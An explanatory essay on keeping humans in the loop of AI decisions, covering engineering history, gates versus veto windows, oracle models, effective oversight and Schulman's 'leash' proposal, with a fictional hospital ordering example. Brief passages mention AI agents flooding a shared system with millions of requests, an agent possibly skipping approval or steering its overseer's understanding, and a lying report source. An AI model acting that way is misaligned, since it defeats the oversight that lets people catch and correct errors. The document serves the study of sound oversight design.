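# Keeping a human in the loop at every stage of AI decision making

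## Where the idea of a human in the loop comes from

The human-in-the-loop principle is that a person should take part in each significant step when AI systems make recommendations, pass them to one another and act on them. It is among the most common advice about using AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) find it in healthcare, in business and in governance frameworks that leave the final decision in high-risk uses to a person. Effective human oversight is also one of the main safeguards in the European Union's AI Act, under which overseers should be able to interpret, override and disregard a system's output.

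People invoke the principle so often now because AI systems have begun to act as well as advise. A recommendation proposes what a person or another AI system should do, such as a suggested dose or a ranked list of job applicants. An action changes something outside the system, for example by sending an order, deleting a file or moving money. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, sending messages and taking actions. Unlike a bad recommendation, which does no damage until someone or something follows it, a bad action may do damage before anyone reads the log. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the AI Act's list of outputs covers predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and that the stakes are, if anything, higher for outputs that trigger actions.

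Developers build agents to work flexibly and without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list, and test before release, every sequence of actions an agent might take. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that someone has to judge an agent's conduct while it runs. Many agents therefore pause and ask their user to approve the next step, which makes the user an overseer as well.

### The loop in control engineering

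The "loop" in the phrase is an engineering term. *Control Systems*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, describes a control system as hardware and software that sense the state of a physical process, compute a correction and apply it. The system then senses the result of its correction and starts again, which makes the sequence a loop.

A household thermostat is the standard example of a feedback loop, and Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, begins with it. The thermostat measures the room temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the furnace on or off, and measures again. The chapter then uses a simplified model of a car to show how much feedback matters. At a set speed of 65 miles per hour, a 1% slope slows the car by 5 miles per hour if the throttle control doesn't use the speedometer reading, and by about a twentieth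 of a mile per hour if it does.

When a person does the work of the controller, as in driving a car, engineers call it manual control. The same textbook repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. On an inspection tour, the supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. The worker was in the loop, but he was controlling the temperature of the thermometer instead of the batch. The textbook's moral is that automatic control is sometimes better than manual control.

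### Aviation, weapons and machine learning

In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched old technical documents for the origin of the phrase. They think engineers were already saying it in the 1940s, and the first clear use they found in print is in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. The early work concerned the aiming of missiles and guns, and it treated the human operator as a part of the machine. Operators adapt, so they can make up for the flaws of a poor system, but this also makes the designer's equations unreliable, because the same operator behaves differently in different loops. In 1954, Birmingham and Taylor wrote that the operator's task should be, wherever practicable, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Birmingham held that mechanical parts should replace people whenever feasible, though people might still monitor a machine for safety.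 The phrase began in a project to simplify the human contribution and, if possible, remove it, which is close to the opposite of what people who use the phrase now want.

Aviation gave the person a larger role. Smith (1967) wrote the "Man in the Loop" volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* for NASA. Early aircraft needed a pilot's constant corrections to stay stable. Autopilots took over that work, and the pilot became a manager of systems. Smith still modelled the pilot mathematically, with a delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds between seeing an error and starting to respond, a further lag for nerves and muscles, and terms for how the pilot adapts to a particular aircraft. The model left out what Smith considered distinctive about people. A conventional controller reacts to the current error, whereas a pilot compares the desired state with the state that will come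 about if nothing changes, and plans a series of actions to reach the desired one.

Smith also saw a lasting difficulty with the principle. A pilot who may have to interrupt an automatic system must already be monitoring it closely, and adjusting to an unfamiliar loop can take 15 to 30 seconds, which may be too long in an emergency. Yet designers gave the pilot command largely by convention, because the pilot was on board anyway. Smith wrote that the question of how much a person should participate had not always been answered scientifically. Later research on aviation and industrial plants, including the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", studied how prolonged monitoring affects an operator's skill.

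In the debate over autonomous weapons, being in the loop came to mean giving permission. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted weapons by the part a person plays in their use:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a person's command.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can do both by itself, but a person can abort the action.
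- With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human action.

Human Rights Watch (2013) cited the armed drones of the time as an example of a human-in-the-loop weapon. The US military calls such weapons "semi-autonomous", a term from a policy directive it issued in the same month as *Losing Humanity*. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive's categories also depend mainly on what the operator does when the weapon selects a target. The Service adds that international forums still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

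American policy does not require a human in the loop. The Department of Defense asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves open when someone must exercise that judgment. An article in War on the Rocks, a military affairs publication, defends this choice. It argues that talk of loops falsely suggests continuous supervision, which even existing conventional weapons lack, and that the judgment that matters is a person's decision to authorise force before the weapon is deployed. On this view, a commander who launches a weapon has exercised that judgment even if the weapon finds its own target an hour later. Under Human Rights Watch's categories, humans would be out of the loop if nobody could call the same weapon back. The two sides disagree about which step needs a person, and the same disagreement arises in any process with more than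 one step.

By 1993, Anderson and Fort found, machine learning researchers were using the phrase in a different sense, for people who train an algorithm. These people might label photographs, correct a transcription or say which of two answers is better. In active learning, a common method, the system repeatedly selects the examples about which it is most uncertain for an annotator to label. Annotators influence how the system will treat future cases but may have no say over any present one. A company that employs them can therefore truthfully say that it keeps humans in the loop even if none of them could stop a decision.

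The user of an AI agent has all of these jobs. In Mitchell and colleagues' account, the user must prevent unintended harm, as a pilot does, and authorise consequential actions, as a weapons operator does, while the user's approvals and corrections may become training data. Combining these jobs has made the terminology inconsistent, and Anderson and Fort list about ten meanings of "human in the loop" alone. One of the most recent comes from an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019, which defined it as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. In the weapons categories, that would be closer to a human on the loop, since the system can run without the person intervening.

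Roughly, a human is in the loop if a decision cannot take effect until a person has contributed to it. A human is on the loop if the system proceeds by default and a person can stop or change what it does. A human is out of the loop if no person contributes or can intervene before the decision takes effect. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch, and turn the comparison into an exact test.

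### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers had meanwhile been looking for finer distinctions. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance. Full manual control was slow and clumsy, and nobody knew how to build a vehicle that worked without an operator. Experimental systems of the period were partly automated. An operator could press a button to have a mechanical arm unscrew a nut and put it in a box, then take back control when the arm had finished.

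Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a set of options, at level 3 a shorter list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether the person hears about it afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

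The scale is useful shorthand, but it presents every step as a small increase in the machine's authority. Baum and Laux object that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind. When the person is away, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

A single number also hides the fact that one system may do several different jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four functions that designers can automate independently, each to a different level:

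- acquiring information
- analysing it
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out

A radiology system, for example, might collect and analyse scans with no human help and leave the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor. The paper was meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It started from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify which of the four functions a person performs, so someone who approves the chosen action may depend entirely on information that a machine gathered and analysed.

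### A fictional example: ordering a medicine

A fictional hospital group uses AI systems to keep its pharmacies stocked. It usually orders 4,000 vials of an injectable antibiotic each month.

A forecasting system reads the stock counts, admissions records and past usage, predicts next month's demand, and recommends an order of 6,000 vials. A buying agent negotiates a price and delivery date with the supplier's AI sales agent, then places the order. A payments agent checks the supplier's invoice against the order and transfers the money. The vials arrive, nurses use them, the stock counts change, and the forecasting system reads the new counts. The process is a loop in the engineer's sense, because each order affects the measurements used to decide the next one.

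The forecasting system only makes recommendations, while the buying and payments agents act. A person could be in the loop or on the loop at any step.

| Step | Functions the AI system performs | A person in the loop | A person on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting stock and reading records | Acquiring information | A pharmacy clerk confirms the counts before the forecasting system uses them | The counts go in automatically, and the clerk can correct them before the forecast runs |
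| Forecasting demand | Analysing information and proposing a quantity | A pharmacist approves the quantity before the buying agent receives it | The quantity goes to the buying agent after two hours unless the pharmacist changes it |
| Negotiating and ordering | Choosing terms and carrying out the purchase | A purchasing manager approves the terms before the buying agent commits to them | The manager follows the messages and can halt the negotiation |
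| Paying | Carrying out the transfer | A finance officer releases each payment | Payments leave at the end of the day unless the officer stops them |

If the hospital group puts no one in any of these places, its staff are out of the loop, and the pharmacist learns of the larger order when the delivery arrives. The supplier has places to fill too. Its sales manager might approve every discount or let the sales agent act unsupervised, and the hospital group may have no way of knowing which.

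Each place gives the person there a different view of the order, so the places are not interchangeable. Suppose the forecast is too high because the admissions records count one ward twice. The clerk who checks the stock counts would find nothing wrong with them. The pharmacist might notice that 6,000 vials is 50% more than usual and ask why. The finance officer would see that the invoice matches the order and would have no reason to hold the payment.

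## What it takes for a person to be in the loop

A manager who signs every order without reading it and a manager who could stop an order but never does might both say they are in the loop. Baum and Laux distinguish the two by asking what would happen if the manager did nothing.

### Gates and veto windows

Their test is what happens by default, when nobody outside the process intervenes. A person is in the loop if the process has no effective output without their contribution. Someone who can prevent, change or override a default output is on the loop.

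The person in the loop works at a gate, a point where the process waits for approval. The person on the loop often has a veto window, a limited time to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. Sheridan and Verplank put these next to each other on their scale, at levels 5 and 6, and they are hard to tell apart when the person has no objection. If a purchasing manager reads an order and is happy with it, the order goes out whether she clicks "approve" at a gate or does nothing during a veto window.

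If she is away or behind with 300 other orders, a gate makes the order wait, but a veto window doesn't. Extending the window from ten minutes to two days makes her more likely to look, but the order still goes through if she doesn't respond. No veto window, however long, is therefore equivalent to a gate. Baum and Laux add that the person at a gate is a necessary cause of every outcome, while a person with a veto becomes a necessary cause only of the outcomes where she uses it.

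Aviation researchers call the gate "management by consent" and the veto "management by exception". The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred management by consent, mainly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. A person is also most likely to let a veto window lapse when time is short and the workload is high. A veto works only if the person intervenes. Olson (2001) reports in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that as automation took over direct control of the aircraft, pilots took fewer wrong actions but more often failed to intervene when they should have.

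Software designers do not always distinguish between the two arrangements. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "hard gate" for irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as deleting data or sending money. For actions such as sending an email, it recommends a "soft gate", where the agent proceeds and the user can undo the result. A soft gate is not a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and users probably cannot undo an email that the recipient has read. The guide also describes what an agent might do when a user does not answer an approval request in time: repeat the request, abandon the task or "proceed with safe default". In the last case, the request is still a gate if the default is to do nothing, but it is a veto window if the default is to carry out the action.

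### Correction during, after and before a decision

Baum and Laux divide the work of a person on the loop by its timing. In synchronous correction, the person can intervene before a decision takes effect, for example during a veto window or an overnight review of a batch of unreleased decisions. Asynchronous correction comes after the decision has taken effect. Someone who reads last week's logs cannot recall last week's orders but can adjust the system to improve next week's. In anticipatory correction, a person sets limits in advance, such as a spending cap, and the system acts freely within them.

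Baum and Laux count limits on a system as anticipatory correction only if they govern a system already in use, suit a particular setting and remain open to revision as people see how the system behaves. These conditions exclude most of engineering, even though every design choice restricts what a system can do later.

A person can change a decision only by correcting it before it takes effect. People who review orders afterwards are out of the loop for each individual order, although they are on the loop for the process that produces them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that an AI agent that consults a person only after taking an irreversible action is notifying that person rather than giving them control.

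Slower forms of correction can catch problems that a person checking single decisions would miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of oversight in a hospital. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer watches for declining accuracy across many cases and eventually retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. The radiologist, who sees one scan at a time, may be unable to notice a slow decline that is obvious in a month's results.

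### The person as an oracle

Baum and Laux's test shows whether a decision needs a person, but not how much that person contributes. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) analyse this contribution with a tool from computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve.

The tool is the oracle machine, a procedure that follows fixed rules except that at certain points it sends a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continues with whatever answer it receives. The rules do not specify how the oracle reaches its answers. In Chiodo and colleagues' model, the developers write the procedure and a person is the oracle. Despite the name, the person may be wrong, tired or inconsistent, and several people may share the role. The procedure consults a person because the developers could not write a rule to supply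 the answer.

The procedure's next step may depend on the answer to a question, so its possible runs form a tree that branches at the questions. A query is real if at least two of the branches that follow it lead to different sets of possible outputs. Suppose the hospital group's forecasting system asks the pharmacist whether a winter outbreak is likely, but a later rule sets the order at 6,000 vials whatever she says. Both answers lead to the same order, so the query is not real. The pharmacist cannot tell this from the question on her screen, because it depends on what the procedure does with her answer.

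Chiodo and colleagues also let the person respond to any query with an emergency stop, which ends the run with no output. They ignore this possibility when they decide whether a query is real. They then distinguish three set-ups, which they illustrate with a route planner for drivers:

- Trivial monitoring has no real queries. The person can stop the procedure but cannot otherwise affect the result. The planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or doesn't.
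- Endpoint action has exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. The planner shows several routes, and the driver picks one.
- Involved interaction has more than one real query, and perhaps no fixed limit. The driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, who is coming and what she needs to bring, and computes between her answers. It may end by suggesting the train.

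In mathematics, a reduction is a method of solving one problem using answers to another. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, which allows one question and takes the answer as final. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows any number of questions with computation in between. A Turing reduction can solve more problems with the same source of answers, and Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction partly for this reason. They also argue that with each real query, the person learns something about what the machine is doing and has another chance to notice a fault. They concede that many small exchanges can disguise superficial engagement and that long exchanges make responsibility harder to trace.

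The number of queries is a poor measure of how hard each one is to answer. Suppose the planner asks 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether speed matters more than fuel economy. The answers pick out one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. The planner could instead work out a route for every combination and let the driver choose from the list. For an ideal oracle the two methods are nearly equivalent, because the planner can bundle any fixed set of questions into one very large question at the end. A driver who spent one second on each route would need about 12 days without sleep to read the list, while 20 questions might take her two minutes.

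With the quicker method, the driver never sees the million or so routes that her answers ruled out, so she has to trust that the planner asked useful questions and applied her answers correctly. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a badly or dishonestly designed machine could ignore the answers, or even do the opposite.

### A person who can only approve or stop

The two accounts disagree about whether a person who can only approve or halt a decision is in the loop. For example, a finance officer might have to release each payment but be unable to change it. Baum and Laux would say the officer is in the loop, because no payment goes out unless the officer releases it. Chiodo and colleagues would call this trivial monitoring, which they equate with being on the loop, because the only payment the officer can release is the one the machine has already worked out.

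The two accounts also disagree in the opposite direction. For Baum and Laux, a pharmacist who has two hours to change the forecast quantity is on the loop, because the forecast goes ahead even if she does nothing. Chiodo and colleagues treat a person's unprompted intervention the same way as an answer to the system's query, so for them her power to change the number makes this an endpoint action, which is a greater role than the finance officer's.

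Which account is more useful depends on why the person is there. If the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, the power to halt may be enough, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves call it a crucial safety role. If the aim is for people to shape the decision, the power to approve or refuse gives them little influence. The finance officer can refuse a bad payment but cannot obtain a better one. A company can therefore show that people approve all its decisions without showing that they influence what is decided. Refusal has more effect if the machine must then produce a different proposal, because the person's answer changes the output, which makes the query to them a real one.

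### The conditions for effective oversight

A person can occupy either position and do no good there. Baum and Laux give the example of someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement. That person is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person is effective only if they meet four conditions:

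- power to intervene, so that their actions make a real difference to the system or its effects
- understanding of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk and give proper weight to other people's interests

An overseer lacks the necessary power if the stop button doesn't work or if the workplace routinely ignores their objections. Sterz and colleagues call such ways of intervening "pseudo-options". Self-control can fail through no fault of the overseer, for example if watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. The job's design can also give the overseer the wrong intentions. A hiring manager who must check an AI system's shortlist for unfairness, but whose job is to invite only the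 strongest candidates, has a reason to leave the shortlist alone.

Olson describes a crash in which the pilots were attentive and well-motivated but did not meet the other two conditions. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots could not work out why the aircraft resisted them, and the autopilot was designed so that pushing against the controls did not override it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

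A person can also fail to understand an action that needs their approval. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios in which the automation needed their consent. Each scenario contained a conflict, such as an air traffic instruction that the automation carried out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to block the action. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

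Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough in a given setting. Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A hospital can check Sterz and colleagues' conditions before it switches a system on, but it can see the effect on harm only afterwards.

Overseers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have found the defects in an AI's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

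### Hard cases

Under Baum and Laux's definition, a manager who must sign every order is in the loop, even if she signs out of routine and has never refused one. Chiodo and colleagues would call her a trivial monitor, and they argue that people with wider powers can end up in the same position. Their example is SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores banks use when deciding on loans. A bank employee could weigh the score against other facts, but if she accepts every applicant above a threshold and rejects everyone below it, a one-line rule would give the same results. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision.

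If the manager approves every order, she may be careless, or every order may have been sound. Her employer could test whether she would refuse a bad one by sending her a few orders with deliberate mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead suggests considering automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve, but the approval record alone can't show whether the approval step is unnecessary or users have stopped paying attention.

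A ten-second veto window puts a person on the loop, because they can stop the action in that time. Whether they can do so sensibly depends on the task. Ten seconds is plenty for a factory worker who sees a colleague's arm in the path of a robot, and Sterz and colleagues count even a reflexive slap on the stop button as effective. It is far too short for a pharmacist to compare an order with three months of admissions, and shorter than the 15 to 30 seconds that Smith thought a pilot might need to adjust to an unfamiliar control loop. If the order lapses after ten seconds of silence instead of going ahead, the window becomes an approval gate with a deadline. The pharmacist still has too little time, but the likely result is a missed order rather than a mistaken order going through.

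Emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to correct it. Baum and Laux allow only anticipatory correction, by someone who can adjust the system's sensitivity or the distance at which it brakes. The same driver may be in the loop for lane changes, if the car needs her confirmation, and on the loop for the choice of route. Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant.

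Chiodo and colleagues describe a fatal crash in 2018 that shows the danger of relying on a driver to step in at the last moment. An Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. A driver watching the road would have had longer to react, but the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, leaving the driver with nothing to do. The arrangement depended on sustained attention, which Sterz and colleagues think a dull job can make impossible.

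A reviewer who sees only the AI system's own summary may not provide an independent check, even with full authority to change the output before it is used. Baum and Laux propose testing for independence by asking whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement without the machine's representations. Dependence on the machine is sometimes intended, as when a surgeon operates with computer imagery that shows tissue boundaries she could not otherwise see. In a review, however, it is a weakness, because any error in the summary passes straight into the reviewer's judgement.

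In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to supervise an agent that uses a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two. In a later study, also of 12 people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not make their final answers meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Both studies were small, but the first participant could have avoided the mistake by looking in the cart. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if the person can independently see what is happening in the loop.

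### The medicine order, step by step

The hospital group could staff its antibiotic order in many ways. The table classifies one of them.

| The person's power | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues | What effective oversight would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk must confirm or correct the stock counts before the forecast runs | In the loop | Endpoint action | A look at the shelves as well as the screen |
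| A pharmacist has two hours to change the forecast quantity | On the loop (synchronous) | Endpoint action | The admissions records, and time to read them |
| A purchasing manager must approve or refuse the negotiated terms | In the loop | Trivial monitoring | Other suppliers' prices, and the freedom to walk away |
| A finance officer must release or hold the payment | In the loop | Trivial monitoring | Evidence that the vials arrived, as well as a matching invoice |

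These labels apply to one step at a time, and Baum and Laux stress that the classification depends on where you draw the boundaries of the process. The order as a whole is an involved interaction because both the clerk and the pharmacist can change what the hospital group buys, even though neither takes part in more than one decision.

Suppose again that a ward is counted twice, raising the order from the usual 4,000 vials to 6,000. The pharmacist is best placed to notice, but she is also the only one of the four whose silence counts as consent. Nothing at any of the three gates would reveal the error, so if she is busy that day, the mistaken order will pass through them all.

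The hospital group could turn her veto window into a gate, but orders would then be delayed whenever she is away. Or the chief pharmacist could set a rule in advance that any order above 5,000 vials waits for a pharmacist's approval. This rule, an example of anticipatory correction, would stop this order at a gate and leave ordinary orders alone. An asynchronous check, such as a monthly comparison of orders with actual use, would probably also reveal the double-counted ward, but only after the hospital group had paid for 2,000 vials it didn't need.

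## What "every stage" means when AI systems advise one another

Anyone who asks for a human at every stage has to say what counts as a stage. Suppose the hospital group's AI systems take 200 actions to complete one monthly antibiotic order. They look up stock and admissions records 120 times, exchange 75 messages with suppliers' sales agents, update three internal files, place one order and make one payment. Staff could approve all 200 actions, or only one or two, and describe either arrangement as keeping a human in the loop.

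### Four readings of the principle

The principle could require a person's approval at any of four sets of points.

| A person approves | What the antibiotic order would require | Who might notice the double-counted ward |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200 approvals, including each lookup and each message | Whoever approves the lookups of admissions records |
| Every significant action | Two approvals, if only the order and the payment count as significant | The purchasing manager, who sees the quantity but not the records behind it |
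| Something in each phase | Four approvals, covering the stock counts, the forecast, the terms and the payment | The pharmacist who approves the forecast |
| Only the final result | One approval | The purchasing manager, again without the records |

Requiring people to approve every action would also satisfy the other three readings, but most of those approvals would be for lookups that change nothing. The other three readings leave gaps. If people approve only significant actions, no one may be involved in the forecasting phase, because the forecasting system only makes recommendations. If they approve something in each phase, they may still miss an important action. For example, a purchasing manager who approves the price has taken part in the ordering phase, even if the buying agent later agrees to an automatic renewal without asking her.

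To be useful, final approval would have to come just before the buying agent places the order. The last action in the process is the payment, and by then the hospital group has a contract and possibly 6,000 vials in its storeroom.

### Schulman's proposal

In a short talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave the clearest statement of the view that people should approve every significant action, though he presented it as a preliminary idea. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) imagined a future in which AI systems basically do what people intend and outperform them at nearly all jobs. Companies would then have strong economic reasons to let AI make their decisions, and AI-run companies might operate much faster than human-run ones. The same could happen in armies and governments.

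Other people had suggested pausing AI development or avoiding kinds of training that might be dangerous. Schulman suggested building capable systems with a limit on their autonomy, which he called a "leash". He admitted that the word was slightly wrong, because the AI would enforce the limit on itself.

Under his rule, an AI must ask a human for approval before it takes a consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just press "Okay". The AI might have to teach them the relevant background and even quiz them to check that they understood.

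Schulman's two examples of consequential actions were a large enough transaction and something that significantly affects a person, such as firing them. He said someone would still have to define the category. He thought developers could start right away, because the rule would already be useful for an AI assistant that is about to spend its user's money or give the user's credentials to another website. Asking first would help prevent phishing, for example. He considered the rule challenging but achievable with the alignment techniques of the time.

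He called the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways". Approvals slow things down, so there would be a lot of pressure to get rid of them. He thought the most serious flaw was that regulators, once involved, would feel pressure to stop AI from doing things it should be able to do. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. If every occupation did the same, the rule could remove many of the benefits of AI.

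Schulman's leash is a gate with the added condition that the overseer must understand the situation. Sterz and colleagues also require this, but Schulman would have the AI test for it. In the antibiotic order, the buying agent would have to explain to the purchasing manager why the hospital group needs 6,000 vials when it usually buys 4,000. Quizzing the manager on which wards account for the increase might reveal that one was counted twice.

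However, the buying agent received only a number. It would have to get the reasons from the forecasting system, and the manager would understand the order only as well as that explanation allowed. The buying agent would also choose what to teach her and grade her answers, and it could fail to ask for her approval at all. The proposal therefore relies heavily on Schulman's assumption that AI systems basically do what people intend.

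### Tests of significance

A spending threshold is the easiest test to apply. If a vial costs $10 and any order above $50,000 needs approval, the mistaken order for 6,000 vials will be held for approval. But if the supplier's sales agent suggests three deliveries of 2,000 vials, and the buying agent orders each separately for $20,000, the full quantity goes through without approval, even if neither agent meant to avoid the limit. Price can also be a poor guide to importance, since cancelling an order may cost nothing but leave a ward without antibiotics.

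Schulman's other test, whether a decision significantly affects a person, works well for firing someone but less well for the antibiotic order, which affects patients nobody can identify in advance.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's mistakes can be costly or impossible to undo. Whether an action can be reversed often depends on how soon someone notices the problem. If the supplier accepts returns for a week, someone must find the error within that week for the hospital group to reverse its order. Failing to act can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a patient needs a medicine that nobody ordered.

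Legal effect is a more formal test, but it would require someone to approve even a box of pens, because every purchase creates a contract. It would also miss the forecast of 6,000 vials, which has no legal effect.

Combining the tests would cover more cases, but they would still apply to one action at a time, and many insignificant actions can have a large effect together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. No reasonable test would have flagged any single request for approval.

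The same thing can happen with purchases. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four AI agents each ran one company in a simulated supply chain, with limits on cash, capacity and order size. Small changes in customer demand grew as they passed up the chain. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of orders from the supplier at the far end was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. Yet for each of the three models tested, the simulation blocked at most 7 of 288 decisions for breaking a limit. A manager who only compared orders with the limits would have approved nearly all of them.

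Amar's figures are rough, since repeating a game with the same customer demand changed some of them by a factor of up to 17. AI is also not the only cause of amplified demand. When nothing disrupted the chain, a textbook ordering formula amplified it about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier.

A limit on the running total guards against small steps better than a limit on each one. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested AI agents in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. Giving each agent a fixed budget was especially effective because it stopped agents that had run out of stock from panic buying. When the agents used the best model and had budgets, shared data and better instructions, their costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams. The hospital group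 could cap its monthly spending on each medicine, which would catch the three orders of 2,000 vials. Someone would still have to decide which orders to add together, since a cap for each supplier would miss an order divided among several.

In Schulman's proposal, people would define a consequential action, but the AI would judge whether a particular action met the definition. An AI that is wrong about an action's effects may be wrong about its significance for the same reason. Double-counting one ward makes an order for 6,000 vials look like a normal response to rising admissions, so a forecasting system instructed to flag unusual orders would not flag this one.

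The chief pharmacist's rule that any order above 5,000 vials needs approval would still work, because it doesn't depend on the admissions records. But a fixed rule misses problems its author didn't foresee, such as an order for 4,500 vials of the wrong antibiotic. The hospital group could use both methods by letting its AI systems request extra approvals but never skip one that a fixed rule requires.

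### When a recommendation is already the decision

Schulman's rule covers actions, but a recommendation may decide the outcome. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered this problem in its ruling on SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company.

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

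The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so the dispute was over whether a score counted as a decision. The Court held that it does when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores.

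The Court also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have made one and so would not have to explain the score. The lender might have to explain the refusal but couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that whether a score counted as a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions applied, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling therefore depends on how people use a score. The same score would presumably not be a decision if the lender often departed from it.

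A bank employee who must approve every refusal is still in the loop under Baum and Laux's definition. They say the definition helps to frame the legal status of a score but does not settle it.

The ruling covers decisions about people, not orders for vials, but its reasoning is useful for those orders too. Suppose the purchasing manager accepts the forecast quantity 98 times out of 100. In practice, the hospital group decides how much to buy when the forecasting system produces its number. Like the lender, the manager approves a number she cannot explain. A rule that people must approve every significant step should therefore cover any recommendation that later steps nearly always follow, even if the recommendation spends no money and changes nothing outside the system.

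### How errors and omissions pass between AI systems

When one AI system advises another, the second system takes the recommendation as given. The buying agent's task is to get a good price for 6,000 vials, not to check whether the hospital group needs that many. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an AI agent typically accepts a flawed input uncritically, where a human colleague might question it.

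Newer models are better at this, at least when they can compare reports. Anthropic tested agents that chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict a true one. As that source lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the accuracy of the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%. The buying agent has only one source for its quantity, so it would have no contradiction to find even if it were suspicious.

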